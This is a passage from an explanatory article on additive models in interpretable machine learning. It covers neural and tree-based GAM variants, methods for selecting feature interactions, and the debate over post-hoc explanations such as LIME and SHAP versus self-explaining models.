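where t1 is 1 if the patient received the first treatment and 0 otherwise, and β1 is the effect of that treatment. Ordinary logistic regression uses the same β1 for everyone. Here a NAM takes the patient's features and returns a personal value, so each β is itself a sum of curves.

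Nobody observes a patient's true β. The records contain only the treatment the patient received and whether the patient died, so a GAM has no true β values to fit. Backpropagation solves this by passing the error in the predicted risk of death back through the β values to the feature networks.

Agarwal and colleagues trained the model on more than 3,000 patients and plotted the estimated treatment benefits against the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell. A high ratio is a sign of inflammation and severe disease. As the ratio rose, the estimated benefits of anticoagulants and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs fell, while that of glucocorticoids, which are stronger anti-inflammatory drugs, rose slightly. The researchers considered this pattern medically plausible.

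However, a plausible curve is not strong evidence of a treatment effect. Doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is, so a curve may reflect who received a drug as well as what the drug did. Agarwal and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that NAMs are not causal models.

They also claim that NAMs are the only non-linear GAMs suitable for this task. This is too strong, because a spline with fixed joints is a weighted sum of fixed functions, and gradient descent can learn its weights in the same way. Ordinary boosted trees, however, can't be trained this way.

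### Smaller and steadier models

NAMs become large when there are many features, because each new feature brings another 6,401 parameters. They also give different curves when training starts from different random weights. The neural basis model of Radenovic and colleagues reduces both problems by sharing one network among all the features. The network takes a single number and returns 100, which are the values of 100 basis functions h1 to h100. Each feature's curve is a mixture of these functions:

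fk(x) = ak,1 · h1(x) + ak,2 · h2(x) + ... + ak,100 · h100(x)

The idea is that features in large datasets are often correlated, so their curves can be built from a shared set of basis functions. Training fits these functions and the mixing weights together. The shared network has 62,820 parameters, and each feature adds only about 100 more. With ten features, a neural basis model is about as large as a NAM, but with 100 it is almost nine times smaller.

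The savings are greatest for text. One dataset of newsgroup articles has 146,016 features, one for each word. A NAM for it would have 984 million parameters and process 23 articles a second, while the neural basis model had 18 million and processed about 9,000. Most words are absent from any given article, so their features have the same value and the shared network can handle them with one calculation.

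Radenovic and colleagues measured stability by training each model 100 times on Californian house prices from different random starts. The standard deviation of the curves averaged 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for neural basis models. The NAM curves diverged mainly where there were few houses, because each feature's own network has little data to learn from there. The shared network in a neural basis model also learns from the other features.

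Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, fixed the basis functions in advance. Their model, GP-NAM, uses 100 cosine waves of different frequencies and learns only the weight of each wave in each curve. With suitably chosen frequencies, the result approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth curves in which nearby inputs have similar outputs.

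| Model | What it learns for each feature | Parameters on a credit dataset with about 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| NAM | A whole network | 262,000 |
| Neural basis model | About 100 mixing weights, plus the shared network | 68,000 |
| GP-NAM | 100 weights on fixed cosine waves | 3,901 |

Fixing the waves turns training into ordinary linear or logistic regression on the cosine values. Training then cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, so for a given set of waves the curves do not depend on a random start. On a loan dataset with five features, one pass through the data took 0.05 seconds on a CPU, compared with 5.5 seconds for a NAM on a GPU.

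Zhang, Barr and Paisley did not expect GP-NAM to beat the deeper models, and on most of their 14 datasets it came close to the best additive model. This suggests that a curve of one variable rarely needs a deep network. GP-NAM is similar to the penalised splines that statisticians already used, since both learn penalised weights on fixed functions. Like those splines, it blurs sudden jumps, because it builds each curve from a sum of smooth waves.

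### Trees that gradient descent can train

Chang and colleagues wanted to combine the sharp steps of trees with the training methods of neural networks. They started from NODE, an unrestricted model made of differentiable trees. A normal tree sends a case entirely to one side of each threshold. NODE replaces this hard choice with a steep ramp from 0 to 1, so a case close to the threshold goes partly to each side. It also replaces the choice of a single feature with a weighted mixture of features. Both replacements have slopes, so gradient descent can adjust them.

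Three changes turn NODE into the additive model NODE-GAM:

1. During the first few thousand training steps, the mixture in each tree gradually narrows until only one feature is left.
2. Every split within a tree uses that same feature.
3. A tree can pass its output to a tree in a later layer only if both use the same feature.

Each tree thus ends up depending on one feature, and the sum of the trees for that feature is its curve. Training determines which features the trees use, so an irrelevant feature may get no trees. NODE-GAM also does not use an ensemble. On the three datasets where Chang and colleagues compared it with a single NAM, its AUC was higher by less than one percentage point each time.

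Gradient training also lets a model learn from unlabelled cases. Chang and colleagues hid 15% of the input values and trained NODE-GAM to reconstruct them from the rest. They then replaced the last layer and trained the model on the real target, using labels for 0.5% to 10% of the cases. Pre-training improved AUC on all but one of the datasets, by up to 6%. But the pre-trained model beat an EBM on only three of six datasets, so an EBM is still worth trying even when there are few labels.

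*ProtoNAM* (2024) borrows from boosting in another way, by treating each layer of a feature's network as one boosting step and penalising the error that remains after every layer. The early layers then learn the main shape of the curve and the later ones add detail. The design was meant to improve accuracy, since neural GAMs still did worse than tree-based ones in the paper's experiments.

### Curves with uncertainty

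An ordinary NAM has no built-in measure of uncertainty, and it may draw a wavy curve for a feature that has no effect. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, address both problems with the LA-NAM. "LA" stands for the Laplace approximation, which works as follows:

1. Before training, assume that the weights of each feature network are probably near zero. A number λ for each feature sets how strong this assumption is.
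2. Train the networks to find the most probable weights given the data.
3. Measure how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from these values. If it gets worse quickly, the data determine the weights well. If it hardly changes, many other weights are almost as plausible.
4. Convert this range of plausible weights into a band around each curve.

Training also adjusts λ for each feature by maximising an estimate of how probable the observed data are under the model. If a feature doesn't help, its λ grows and its curve flattens to zero. The estimate is computed from the training data, so the LA-NAM needs no validation set. For the ordinary NAM, these experiments set aside 12.5% of the training data for validation.

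On artificial data with a useless feature, the LA-NAM learned a flat curve for that feature, while the NAM learned a jumpy one. When predicting deaths among 14,960 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-III database, the LA-NAM had an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.776 for the NAM, and its curves were smoother. The difference was smaller on a second hospital dataset, where the LA-NAM had an AUC of 0.901 and the NAM 0.896.

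To keep the calculation manageable, Bouchiat and colleagues treat the weights of different feature networks as independent. Each band therefore shows only how much its curve could vary if all the other curves stayed fixed. When two features are correlated, one curve can rise while the other falls with little effect on the predictions, and the bands leave out this uncertainty.

In the MIMIC-III data, for example, the blood measurements bicarbonate and anion gap are linearly related, and both can indicate that the blood is too acidic. Of the two, the LA-NAM used only the anion gap to predict the risk of death, and its curve for bicarbonate is flat. This makes the model simpler, but a doctor could wrongly conclude that bicarbonate carries no information about the risk.

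### Networks that output a GAM

All the methods so far train a new model for each dataset. *GAMformer* (Mueller, Siems and colleagues, 2024) trains one large network in advance, which then produces a GAM for any new table in a single pass. The network is a transformer, the type used in large language models. It builds on TabPFN, an earlier pretrained transformer that predicts the missing labels in a table directly but doesn't show how it arrives at them.

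GAMformer takes a labelled training table as input and divides each feature into 64 bins with roughly equal numbers of cases. The 12 layers of its transformer alternate between combining information across the features of one case and across the cases for one feature. The transformer outputs 64 numbers for each feature and class, and these numbers are the curves. GAMformer then uses the curves to make predictions in the same way as an EBM.

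Mueller and colleagues trained the transformer entirely on artificial tables, which they generated from random causal diagrams and random smooth functions. For each table, the transformer produced curves from some of the rows, and the training procedure measured how well those curves predicted the other rows. Backpropagation then adjusted the transformer's 50.8 million parameters. These parameters stay fixed after training, so a user with a new table doesn't have to choose a learning rate or number of rounds.

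On real classification datasets, GAMformer was about as accurate as other leading GAMs. Mueller and colleagues also compared it with EBMs on simple artificial problems with 2 to 64 features and 32 to 512 training cases. GAMformer had an equal or higher AUC in 28 of the 30 combinations. With 64 features and 512 cases, its AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.89 for EBMs. The two exceptions were among the smallest samples. In one of them, with 64 features and 32 cases, GAMformer was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.49 compared with 0.63 for EBMs.

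GAMformer's curves were also noticeably smoother than the EBM's, which Mueller and colleagues suggest may be a bias learned in pre-training. If so, part of a curve's shape comes from the artificial tables and not from the user's data, probably most when the user has few cases. The curves still describe exactly how the model predicts, but a reader who wants to know whether a smooth trend is real should check it with another method.

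The method also has practical limits. The pre-training covered tables of up to 100 features, the experiments had at most ten classes, and the computation needed to produce the curves grows with the square of both the number of features and the number of cases. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained networks for a narrower task, choosing which interactions a GAM should include.

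Other designs from 2026 change the feature networks. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, add a layer that selects features during training, which reduces computation and model size. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) gives each feature several small networks and weights them according to the context of each case. The same age can then contribute different amounts for different patients, so one fixed curve no longer describes the effect of age. *BAM* (2026) instead restricts each function to a compact formula, on the grounds that free-form curves can be hard to interpret even when a reader can see all of them.

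## How do these models handle features that interact?

A plain GAM cannot represent interactions, so the usual remedy is to add functions of pairs of features. The model is still a sum, and a reader can view each new function as a heat map. But there are far more pairs than features, so the training procedure has to select among them, and heat maps are harder to read than curves. Several designs from 2026 are intended to capture interactions in a more readable form.

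### AND and exclusive-or

In a simple example, two features can each be 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Under AND, the target is 1 only if both features are 1. Under exclusive-or, it is 1 if exactly one is.

| x1 | x2 | AND | Best additive fit | Exclusive-or | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
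| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

For AND, the additive function with the smallest squared error is −1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2, which is wrong by 1/4 at every point. The fit is still useful, because a cut-off at 1/2 separates the ones from the zeros. For exclusive-or, the best additive fit is the constant 1/2. Both features' curves are flat, so a reader would conclude that neither feature matters, although together they determine the target.

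An additive model of two binary features has only three adjustable numbers: an intercept and one step per feature. There are four combinations to fit, so the model cannot capture one pattern, a checkerboard with one value where the features agree and the opposite value where they differ. When the model is fitted to AND, the remaining errors are +1/4 where the features agree and −1/4 where they differ. For exclusive-or, they are −1/2 and +1/2. Adding a function of both features makes either fit exact, because it can take a separate value for each combination.

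### Adding pairs to the sum

The GA2M of Lou and colleagues has the equation of a GAM with a second sum:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The first sum covers all the features and the second covers selected pairs. The most thorough way to select them would be to try every remaining pair on the current residuals, add the best one, refit the whole model and start again. That is too slow for large datasets, so Lou and colleagues split the work into two stages:

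1. Fit the single-feature functions by boosting until they stop improving.
2. Freeze these functions, and fit the pair functions to the residuals.

The single-feature curves explain as much as they can before any pair term enters the model. The drawback is that the curves cannot be adjusted once the pair terms are added.

Ordinary decision trees are poorly suited to the second stage. A tree normally chooses its first split using one feature alone, but after the first stage no such split helps much, so the choice is close to random. In exclusive-or, for example, splitting on x1 leaves an average of 1/2 on both sides. Lou and colleagues instead search for three cuts together, one on the first feature and a separate cut on the second feature on each side of it. They also try this with the features swapped and keep the better result.

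### Choosing pairs with FAST

Fitting a full function to every pair just to see which ones matter would take too long. Lou and colleagues' ranking method, FAST, uses a very crude model of each pair instead:

1. Compute the residuals of the single-feature model, and divide each feature into bins. Lou and colleagues used eight.
2. For a given pair, place one cut on each feature. The two cuts divide the plane into four quadrants.
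3. Predict the average residual in each quadrant, and calculate how much squared error this removes.
4. Try every combination of cuts, which is 49 combinations with eight bins. The largest reduction is the strength of the pair.
5. Do the same for every pair, and rank the pairs by strength.

If a quadrant contains n cases whose residuals add up to S, predicting their average residual reduces the squared error by S²/n. Suppose each combination in the exclusive-or example has 100 cases. The residuals in each quadrant add up to +50 or −50, so the reduction is 2,500/100 = 25 per quadrant and 100 in total. This is the entire squared error, since each of the 400 cases has a squared residual of 1/4.

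FAST saves time by reading the data once, recording the number of cases and the sum of their residuals for every combination of bins, instead of returning to the data for each combination of cuts. Running totals then give the sum of the residuals in the lower-left quadrant for any two cuts, and subtraction gives the sums in the other three. Suppose all the residuals add up to 0, those left of the vertical cut to 30, those below the horizontal cut to 10, and those in the lower-left quadrant to 25. The sum in the upper-left quadrant is then 30 − 25 = 5, in the lower-right 10 − 25 = −15, and in the upper-right 0 − 30 − (−15) = −15.

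Lou and colleagues tested FAST's ranking on 10,000 artificial cases with ten features and 11 truly interacting pairs. FAST ranked ten of the 11 at the top. It ranked the other below a false pair, but that interaction was so weak that its heat map looked no more convincing than the false pair's. Two older methods, ANOVA and Grove, ranked all 11 correctly. Grove took almost a week, whereas FAST took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the single-feature model. The ranking itself took less than one second.

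FAST's ranking needs many cases when there are many features. In tests on random functions with ten features and a million cases, it usually ranked every true pair above every false one. With 100 features and 1,000 interactions, it needed at least a million cases to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It did poorly when there were fewer cases than pairs. An interaction that changes sign many times across the plane would rank low, because most of it would average out within the quadrants.

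Correlated features are another source of error. If x3 closely follows x2, a true interaction between x1 and x2 makes x1 and x3 appear to interact too. Lou and colleagues created such a case, and FAST proposed a false pair. When they fitted all the proposed pairs together, the false pair's weight shrank quickly as boosting continued. A high rank in FAST is therefore weaker evidence of an interaction than a large term in the finished model.

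FAST is also available separately through InterpretML's *measure_interactions* function, which returns the ranked pairs with their strengths. It uses up to 32 bins per feature by default. The function can start from an existing model's scores, so a user can check which interactions that model has missed.

### How much the pairs help

Lou and colleagues compared GAMs and GA2Ms on ten real datasets. Where there were too many feature pairs to include them all, they compared models using the 1,000 pairs that FAST ranked highest with models using 1,000 random pairs.

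| Dataset | GAM | With random pairs | With pairs from FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications (RMSE) | 21.62 | 11.37 | 10.59 |
| Californian house prices (RMSE) | 5.76 | – | 5.00 |
| Letter recognition (error rate, %) | 17.84 | – | 8.62 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s (error rate, %) | 3.95 | 3.53 | 2.91 |
| Spam (error rate, %) | 5.09 | 5.04 | 4.78 |
| Particle physics (error rate, %) | 28.83 | 28.82 | 28.20 |

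Adding pairwise terms reduced RMSE by 16% and error rates by 19% on average over all ten datasets. Errors roughly halved on the telecommunications and letter data and fell by 26% on the handwritten digits, but by only 2% to 13% on the other seven.

Random pairs did almost as well as FAST on the telecommunications data, but that dataset has fewer than 1,200 pairs, so a random 1,000 includes most of the useful ones. The handwritten digits data is a better test of the ranking because its 5,000 features form about 12.5 million pairs. FAST's pairs reduced the error rate on the digits by 1.04 percentage points, while random pairs reduced it by 0.42.

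The most accurate of these models were intelligible only in principle, because nobody can study 1,000 heat maps. Lou and colleagues suggest starting with the terms that matter most, measured by the standard deviation of each term's contribution over the data. For a web-search dataset with more than 130 features, they plotted only the ten strongest curves and the ten strongest pairs.

### Reading a heat map

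The axes of a heat map are the two features, and the colour at each point shows how much the pair term adds to the score. To explain a prediction, a reader looks up one value on each curve and one on each heat map, then adds them all to the intercept.

Suppose the hospital model gains a heat map for age and earlier admissions. It stands at +0.5 for a patient of 40 with three admissions and at −0.1 for a patient of 78 with three. The score of the younger patient is now

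−2.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = −1.7

and the predicted risk rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The older patient's risk falls slightly, from 0.31 to 0.29. The admissions curve still stands at +0.4 for both patients, but that number no longer covers everything that three admissions do to the score. The heat map contains the rest, and it belongs to both features at once. How much of the effect ends up in the map and how much in the curves is partly a matter of convention, which purification settles.

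A feature that appears in seven pairs has one curve and seven heat maps, so its effect on a given case is spread over eight plots. This is one reason to cap the number of terms. The number of possible terms also grows quickly, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a function of three features can't be drawn as a single flat map. Each extra term needs data and computing time, and gives the model another chance to fit noise.

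According to *BAM*, the InterpretML package now caps the number of pairs at five per feature by default. For a small table, this can be enough to include every pair. The Californian housing data, for example, have eight features and only 28 pairs, which is below the cap of 40. *BAM* lowered the cap to half a pair per feature for a figure meant for human readers, and still found the number of plots hard to take in.

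### Pairs in neural networks

A neural GA2M can use a network with two inputs for each pair. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, combined this with strict rules about which terms the model may keep. Training has three stages:

1. Train one network per feature. Rank the features by how much their contributions vary, add them back one at a time, and keep the shortest list whose validation error is within 1% of the lowest.
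2. Rank the pairs with FAST, considering only pairs in which at least one feature survived the first stage. Train networks for at most 20 of them, and prune these in the same way.
3. Train all the remaining networks together for a while, so that the curves can adjust to the pairs.

Statisticians call the condition in the second stage weak heredity. Strong heredity would require both features to have survived.

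On artificial data with 100 features, of which 94 were irrelevant, GAMI-Net kept exactly the curves for the six relevant features and the two pairs that truly interacted. An EBM kept all 100 curves and 20 pairs, and the true effects made up only about 80% of the variation in its terms. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, GAMI-Net kept 11 of 16 curves and eight of 20 pairs. Over 20 further regression datasets, GAMI-Net's shorter models were about as accurate as EBMs.

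GAMI-Net's weak heredity rule would miss an exclusive-or interaction. Each feature's individual curve is flat, so the first stage would prune both features and the second would never consider the pair. Yang and colleagues found that removing the rule made no real difference on the two datasets where they tried it, and they cite a survey of published experiments in support of heredity. Pure exclusive-or patterns are probably rare in real tables, but their absence from a GAMI-Net is not evidence that the data contains none.

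Chang and colleagues extend NODE-GAM to NODE-GA2M by giving each tree two features instead of one, with splits that alternate between them. Connected trees must now share both features. The model learns which pairs to use by gradient descent while the rest of it trains, so it needs no separate ranking of pairs.

In their results, how much pairs help also depends on the dataset. On hourly bicycle rentals, adding pairs lowered the RMSE from 100.7 to 49.8 for NODE-GAM and from 100.0 to 50.1 for EBMs. On six binary classification datasets, pairs changed the AUC of either model by at most 1.4 percentage points, and on one of them NODE-GA2M did slightly worse than NODE-GAM.

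GRAND-SLAMIN (2023) also learns which pairs to include by gradient descent on tree-based functions, with constraints that keep the selection sparse. With default settings, it had an RMSE of 58.0 on the bicycle data in *BAM*'s experiments, almost the same as NODE-GA2M's 57.6 and worse than the EBM's 49.4. Neither neural method was tuned, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they can perform.

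### Selecting terms when there are thousands of features

Modelling every pair of features with neural networks becomes impractical at around 100 features. In tests by Kishimoto and colleagues, NAMs and neural basis models that included every pair ran out of memory beyond that point. The researchers address this with a feature-selection layer, which predates the 2026 version of their paper. Shirakawa Lab's *Accepted to PAKDD 2024* (2024) announced the layer's presentation at a conference in May 2024.

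The user sets the number of single-feature and two-feature functions, for example 500 of each. Each input to a function starts as a mixture of features and, as in NODE-GAM, narrows to a single feature, here over the first 4,000 training steps. The selection then stays fixed while the functions continue to train. With 500 features, a NAM with all pairs would have 850 million parameters, compared with 7.5 million for a model with 500 functions of each kind.

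Kishimoto and colleagues tested the method on six classification datasets with 561 to 5,000 features. On images of clothing, with each pixel as a feature, a NAM classified 86.3% correctly, and the model with 500 selected pairs classified 89.5% correctly. On an anonymised dataset with 4,296 features, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.1%. But on two datasets, plain logistic regression, which uses neither curves nor pairs, beat every other model.

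The layer's selections were usually better than those of a simple filter that scores each feature separately before training. With only 50 single-feature functions, accuracy on the clothing images was 82.0% with the layer and 56.7% with the filter. Separate scores don't account for neighbouring pixels carrying nearly the same information. However, the filter did better on the anonymised dataset, and Kishimoto and colleagues say the advantages of their models fade below 100 features. The layer makes training feasible, but a model with 500 curves and 500 heat maps is still hard to understand because it is far too large to read in full.

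### Groups of three or more

Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, extended neural additive models to larger groups. Their model, SIAN, first trains an ordinary deep network on all the features and then searches that network for interactions:

1. Measure how strongly each single feature affects the network's output, and keep the features above a threshold.
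2. Consider a pair only if more than half of its single features passed, which in practice means both. Measure the interaction of each such pair, and keep the strong ones.
3. Consider a group of three only if at least two of its three pairs passed, and continue in this way up to a chosen group size.
4. Train a new additive model with one small network for each feature or group that passed.

The strength of a group of features is the average square of a mixed derivative. For a pair, this measures how much the slope of the output along one feature changes as the other feature changes. For a single feature, it is the average squared slope. By this definition, the features in exclusive-or pass the first step, because the output rises with x1 when x2 is 0 and falls when x2 is 1. These two slopes cancel in an averaged curve, but squaring them before averaging prevents that.

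The table gives the mean squared error on four datasets as the largest permitted group grows.

| Largest group | Bicycle rentals | Californian house prices | Song release year | Household energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.860 | 0.718 |
| 2 features | 0.127 | 0.302 | 0.842 | 0.763 |
| 3 features | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.831 | 0.808 |
| 5 features | 0.149 | 0.272 | 0.821 | 0.801 |
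| Ordinary deep network | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

On the bicycle data, nearly all the improvement came from adding pairwise terms. The term for hour and working day alone accounted for more than half of the variance in rentals. Rentals peak at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days, but are steady through the afternoon on other days. On the energy data, larger groups of features increased the error, which suggests overfitting. On the song data, the deep network still beat the model with groups of five, so Enouen and Liu infer that some important interactions there involve more than five features.

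They also extended NODE-GAM to use the groups of three features they had selected. This reduced its error on house prices from 0.222 with pairs to 0.175, a larger improvement than SIAN got from going beyond pairs.

Larger groups of features are harder to display. For the joint effect of latitude, longitude and population on house prices, Enouen and Liu drew separate maps for low and high population in three parts of California. A reader has to compare the maps to see the interaction, and the maps do not show populations between the two chosen values.

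### Several curves for one feature

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces heat maps with extra curves. In its model, CALM, a feature can have several curves, and simple conditions on other features determine which one applies. For exclusive-or, x1 could have a rising curve when x2 = 0 and a falling one when x2 = 1.

In the bicycle model, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m. the contribution is +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. Training works as follows:

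1. Train an unrestricted model, by default XGBoost, to find the interactions.
2. For each feature, measure how much its effect in that model differs from case to case. If it differs a lot, grow a small decision tree on the other features that divides the cases into regions where the effect is more uniform. The default limit of two levels allows up to four curves per feature.
3. Keep only the trees that noticeably improve an additive imitation of the XGBoost model. If the hour and the working day interact, one of the two trees is usually enough.
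4. Fit all the curves to the real data by boosting, using only the cases in a curve's region to update it.

With two levels of conditions, CALM can represent an interaction among three features, which a heat map of two features cannot. On artificial data in which the signs of two features determined the curve of a third, CALM reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.99, and an EBM with pairs reached 0.71. Heat maps are better suited to interactions that vary smoothly, because CALM has to approximate these with a few separate curves. In a test with such an interaction, the EBM reached 0.97 and CALM 0.96.

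On 24 real datasets, CALM was clearly more accurate than a plain EBM on 11 and about equal on 13. Compared with an EBM with pairwise terms, it was more accurate on one, about equal on 12 and less accurate on 11. But CALM added fewer plots, about eight curves per dataset compared with about 15 heat maps for the EBM with pairwise terms.

The model is harder to read where it has what the paper calls hidden jumps. In the bicycle model, temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 and another from 7 onwards, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 changes the contribution of temperature as well as that of the hour. A dotted line on the hour plot marks this point, and the extra change is between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the case. Away from such lines, a reader can get exact changes in the prediction from the curves. For example, going from 8 to 10 a.m. on a working day lowers the prediction by 353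 rentals. In the GA2M used for comparison, the same change lowered it by 257 to 430 in most cases, depending on other features.

In a user study, 25 participants answered questions about the effect of the hour, once with CALM's curves and once with a GA2M's curve and heat maps. They got 54% right with CALM and 34% with the GA2M. The study did not balance the order of the two conditions or the datasets between participants, so practice or an easier dataset could explain part of the difference. The questions were also about how the prediction changes when one feature moves, which CALM is designed to show. Even so, 34% is a poor score for plots that researchers routinely call interpretable, and the 13 participants with advanced knowledge of machine learning got only 31% right with the GA2M.

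### Pair terms shaped as ellipses

*BAM* keeps the heat maps but limits each one to a single hill or valley with elliptical contours, which fades to zero away from its centre. Eight numbers describe it: the height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle, and four widths, since the slope may differ on each side of the centre. Gradient descent finds these numbers and also selects the two features by narrowing a mixture of features, as NODE-GAM does. Because the result depends on the random start, BAM trains ten models and keeps the one with the lowest training error.

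In the paper's example, a model predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic using three terms. One raises the log-odds of survival for women in first class, another lowers them for adults in third class, and the last gives a further increase to women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the terms contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. With an intercept of −0.010, the score is about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of the score comes from the term for adults in third class.

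With 15 terms, BAM had an RMSE of 66.0 on the bicycle data, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for one with pairs. On Californian house prices, its RMSE was 0.589, worse than the EBM's 0.550 without pairs and 0.462 with them. So a few ellipses can capture a strong interaction, but flexible curves work better when the details of each feature matter.

BAM has no separate curves for single features, except when both inputs of a term select the same one. To find the overall effect of age, a reader has to add up the relevant slices of every ellipse that involves age. The formula produces smooth contours, which make the model easy to check but are not evidence that the true relationship is smooth. A sharp threshold in the data would appear as a gentle slope or not at all.

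### A penalty that moves the model towards a GAM

*Neural Additive Experts* lets the user choose how additive the model should be. Each feature has its own small networks, called experts. A gate takes all the features of a case as input and assigns weights to each feature's experts, with the weights for each feature adding up to 1. The feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs, and the score is still the sum of the features' contributions.

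The model represents interactions through the gate. In exclusive-or, for example, x1 could have one expert that rises and one that falls, with the value of x2 determining which gets more weight. The training objective penalises differences between a feature's experts, with strength λ. If λ is very large, the experts become identical, the gate has no effect, and the model is a GAM.

The paper measures additivity as the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains, averaged over features. It is 1 for a GAM. On Californian house prices, the results were:

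| λ | Additivity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

In the same experiments, the RMSE was 0.559 for an EBM without pairs, 0.492 for one with pairs and 0.443 for XGBoost. With a weak penalty, neural additive experts came close to XGBoost, but their accuracy depended on the interactions. Once additivity reached 0.90, they did worse than an EBM with pairs. Users can adjust the penalty to trade accuracy for additivity. Judging by the table, λ = 1 seems a better choice for these data than the default of 0.1, since it gains some additivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

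The plot for each feature has two curves showing the highest and lowest outputs of its experts at every value. The feature's contribution always lies between them, even for cases unlike the training data. For longitudes between −120 and −119, the band between the curves is wide and most houses are near its lower edge. A separate plot of the interaction with latitude shows that coastal locations raise the price, while others at the same longitude may lower it.

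A band contains much less information than a curve. In exclusive-or, the band for x1 could run from −1/2 to +1/2 at both values of x1, and the plot would not show that x2 decides between the two ends. *Neural Additive Experts* counts one plot per feature as the full explanation, compared with a plot for every feature and pair in a GA2M. But these plots are not enough to reproduce a prediction, because they omit the gate's weights. The gate has a separate matrix for every ordered pair of features, including each feature with itself. With the paper's standard settings, a gate for eight housing features has 64 matrices of 512 numbers each, or 32,768 numbers that no plot displays.

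## In what sense does an additive model explain itself?

An additive model explains itself in the sense that its plots show the functions that produce its predictions. In an EBM, the plot for age shows the table in which the program looks up age, so readers don't need a separate method to find out how the model used age. Agarwal and colleagues likewise call the graphs of NAMs "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction".

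Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computes. An additive model's explanation is faithful by construction, because the score is just the sum of the contributions. Faithfulness concerns only how the model gets from a patient's features to a score, so the curves may still be hard to read or untrue of patients in general.

### Explanations produced afterwards

An unrestricted model has no such curves, so its users turn to post-hoc explanations. LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods, and both give each feature a number for a single prediction. LIME works like this:

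1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example with a different income or age.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original case.
4. Report the linear model's weights as the explanation.

The explanation therefore comes from a second model, which is accurate only where a straight line fits the original model. SHAP instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It introduces the case's feature values one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

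Post-hoc explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP can go wrong. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests in which the best feature-importance method reached only about 85% agreement with the model it was meant to explain. Sullivan also cites an attack that hid a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, added slight noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The network's predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed considerably.

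### Rudin's argument and the reply

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that these failures are unavoidable. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so if the model is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

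Even close agreement would not be enough, because two models can make the same predictions from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, with race as a feature, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Rudin prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

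The main reply is that science often uses falsehoods that are helpful. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares LIME to the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they did not interact and still helps people understand how pressure and volume are related. LIME similarly leaves out features that make little difference and draws attention to a few patterns that matter. On this view, an explanation can give real understanding without matching the model exactly.

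Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but points out that some simplifications mislead. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance methods often fail as idealisations too. Physicists know the gas law works at low pressure and high temperature, but a LIME user rarely knows how far from the case being explained the straight line still fits.

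*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues on more practical grounds that approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and can help clinicians justify their decisions.

These replies rebut the claim that an imperfect explanation is worthless, but they are no reason to prefer one when an additive model predicts equally well, since no accuracy is lost by using the model that explains itself exactly. Rudin also assumes that an explanation is a complete rival model. A set of SHAP values is only a list of numbers about one case, so it can be exactly right by its own definition and still leave out too much to replace the model.

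### Weights that change from case to case

Additive models are not the only models with built-in explanations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks (2025)* sorts such networks into five types, which explain themselves through attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. An influential general form is the self-explaining neural network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola:

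f(x) = θ1(x) · h1(x) + θ2(x) · h2(x) + ... + θk(x) · hk(x)

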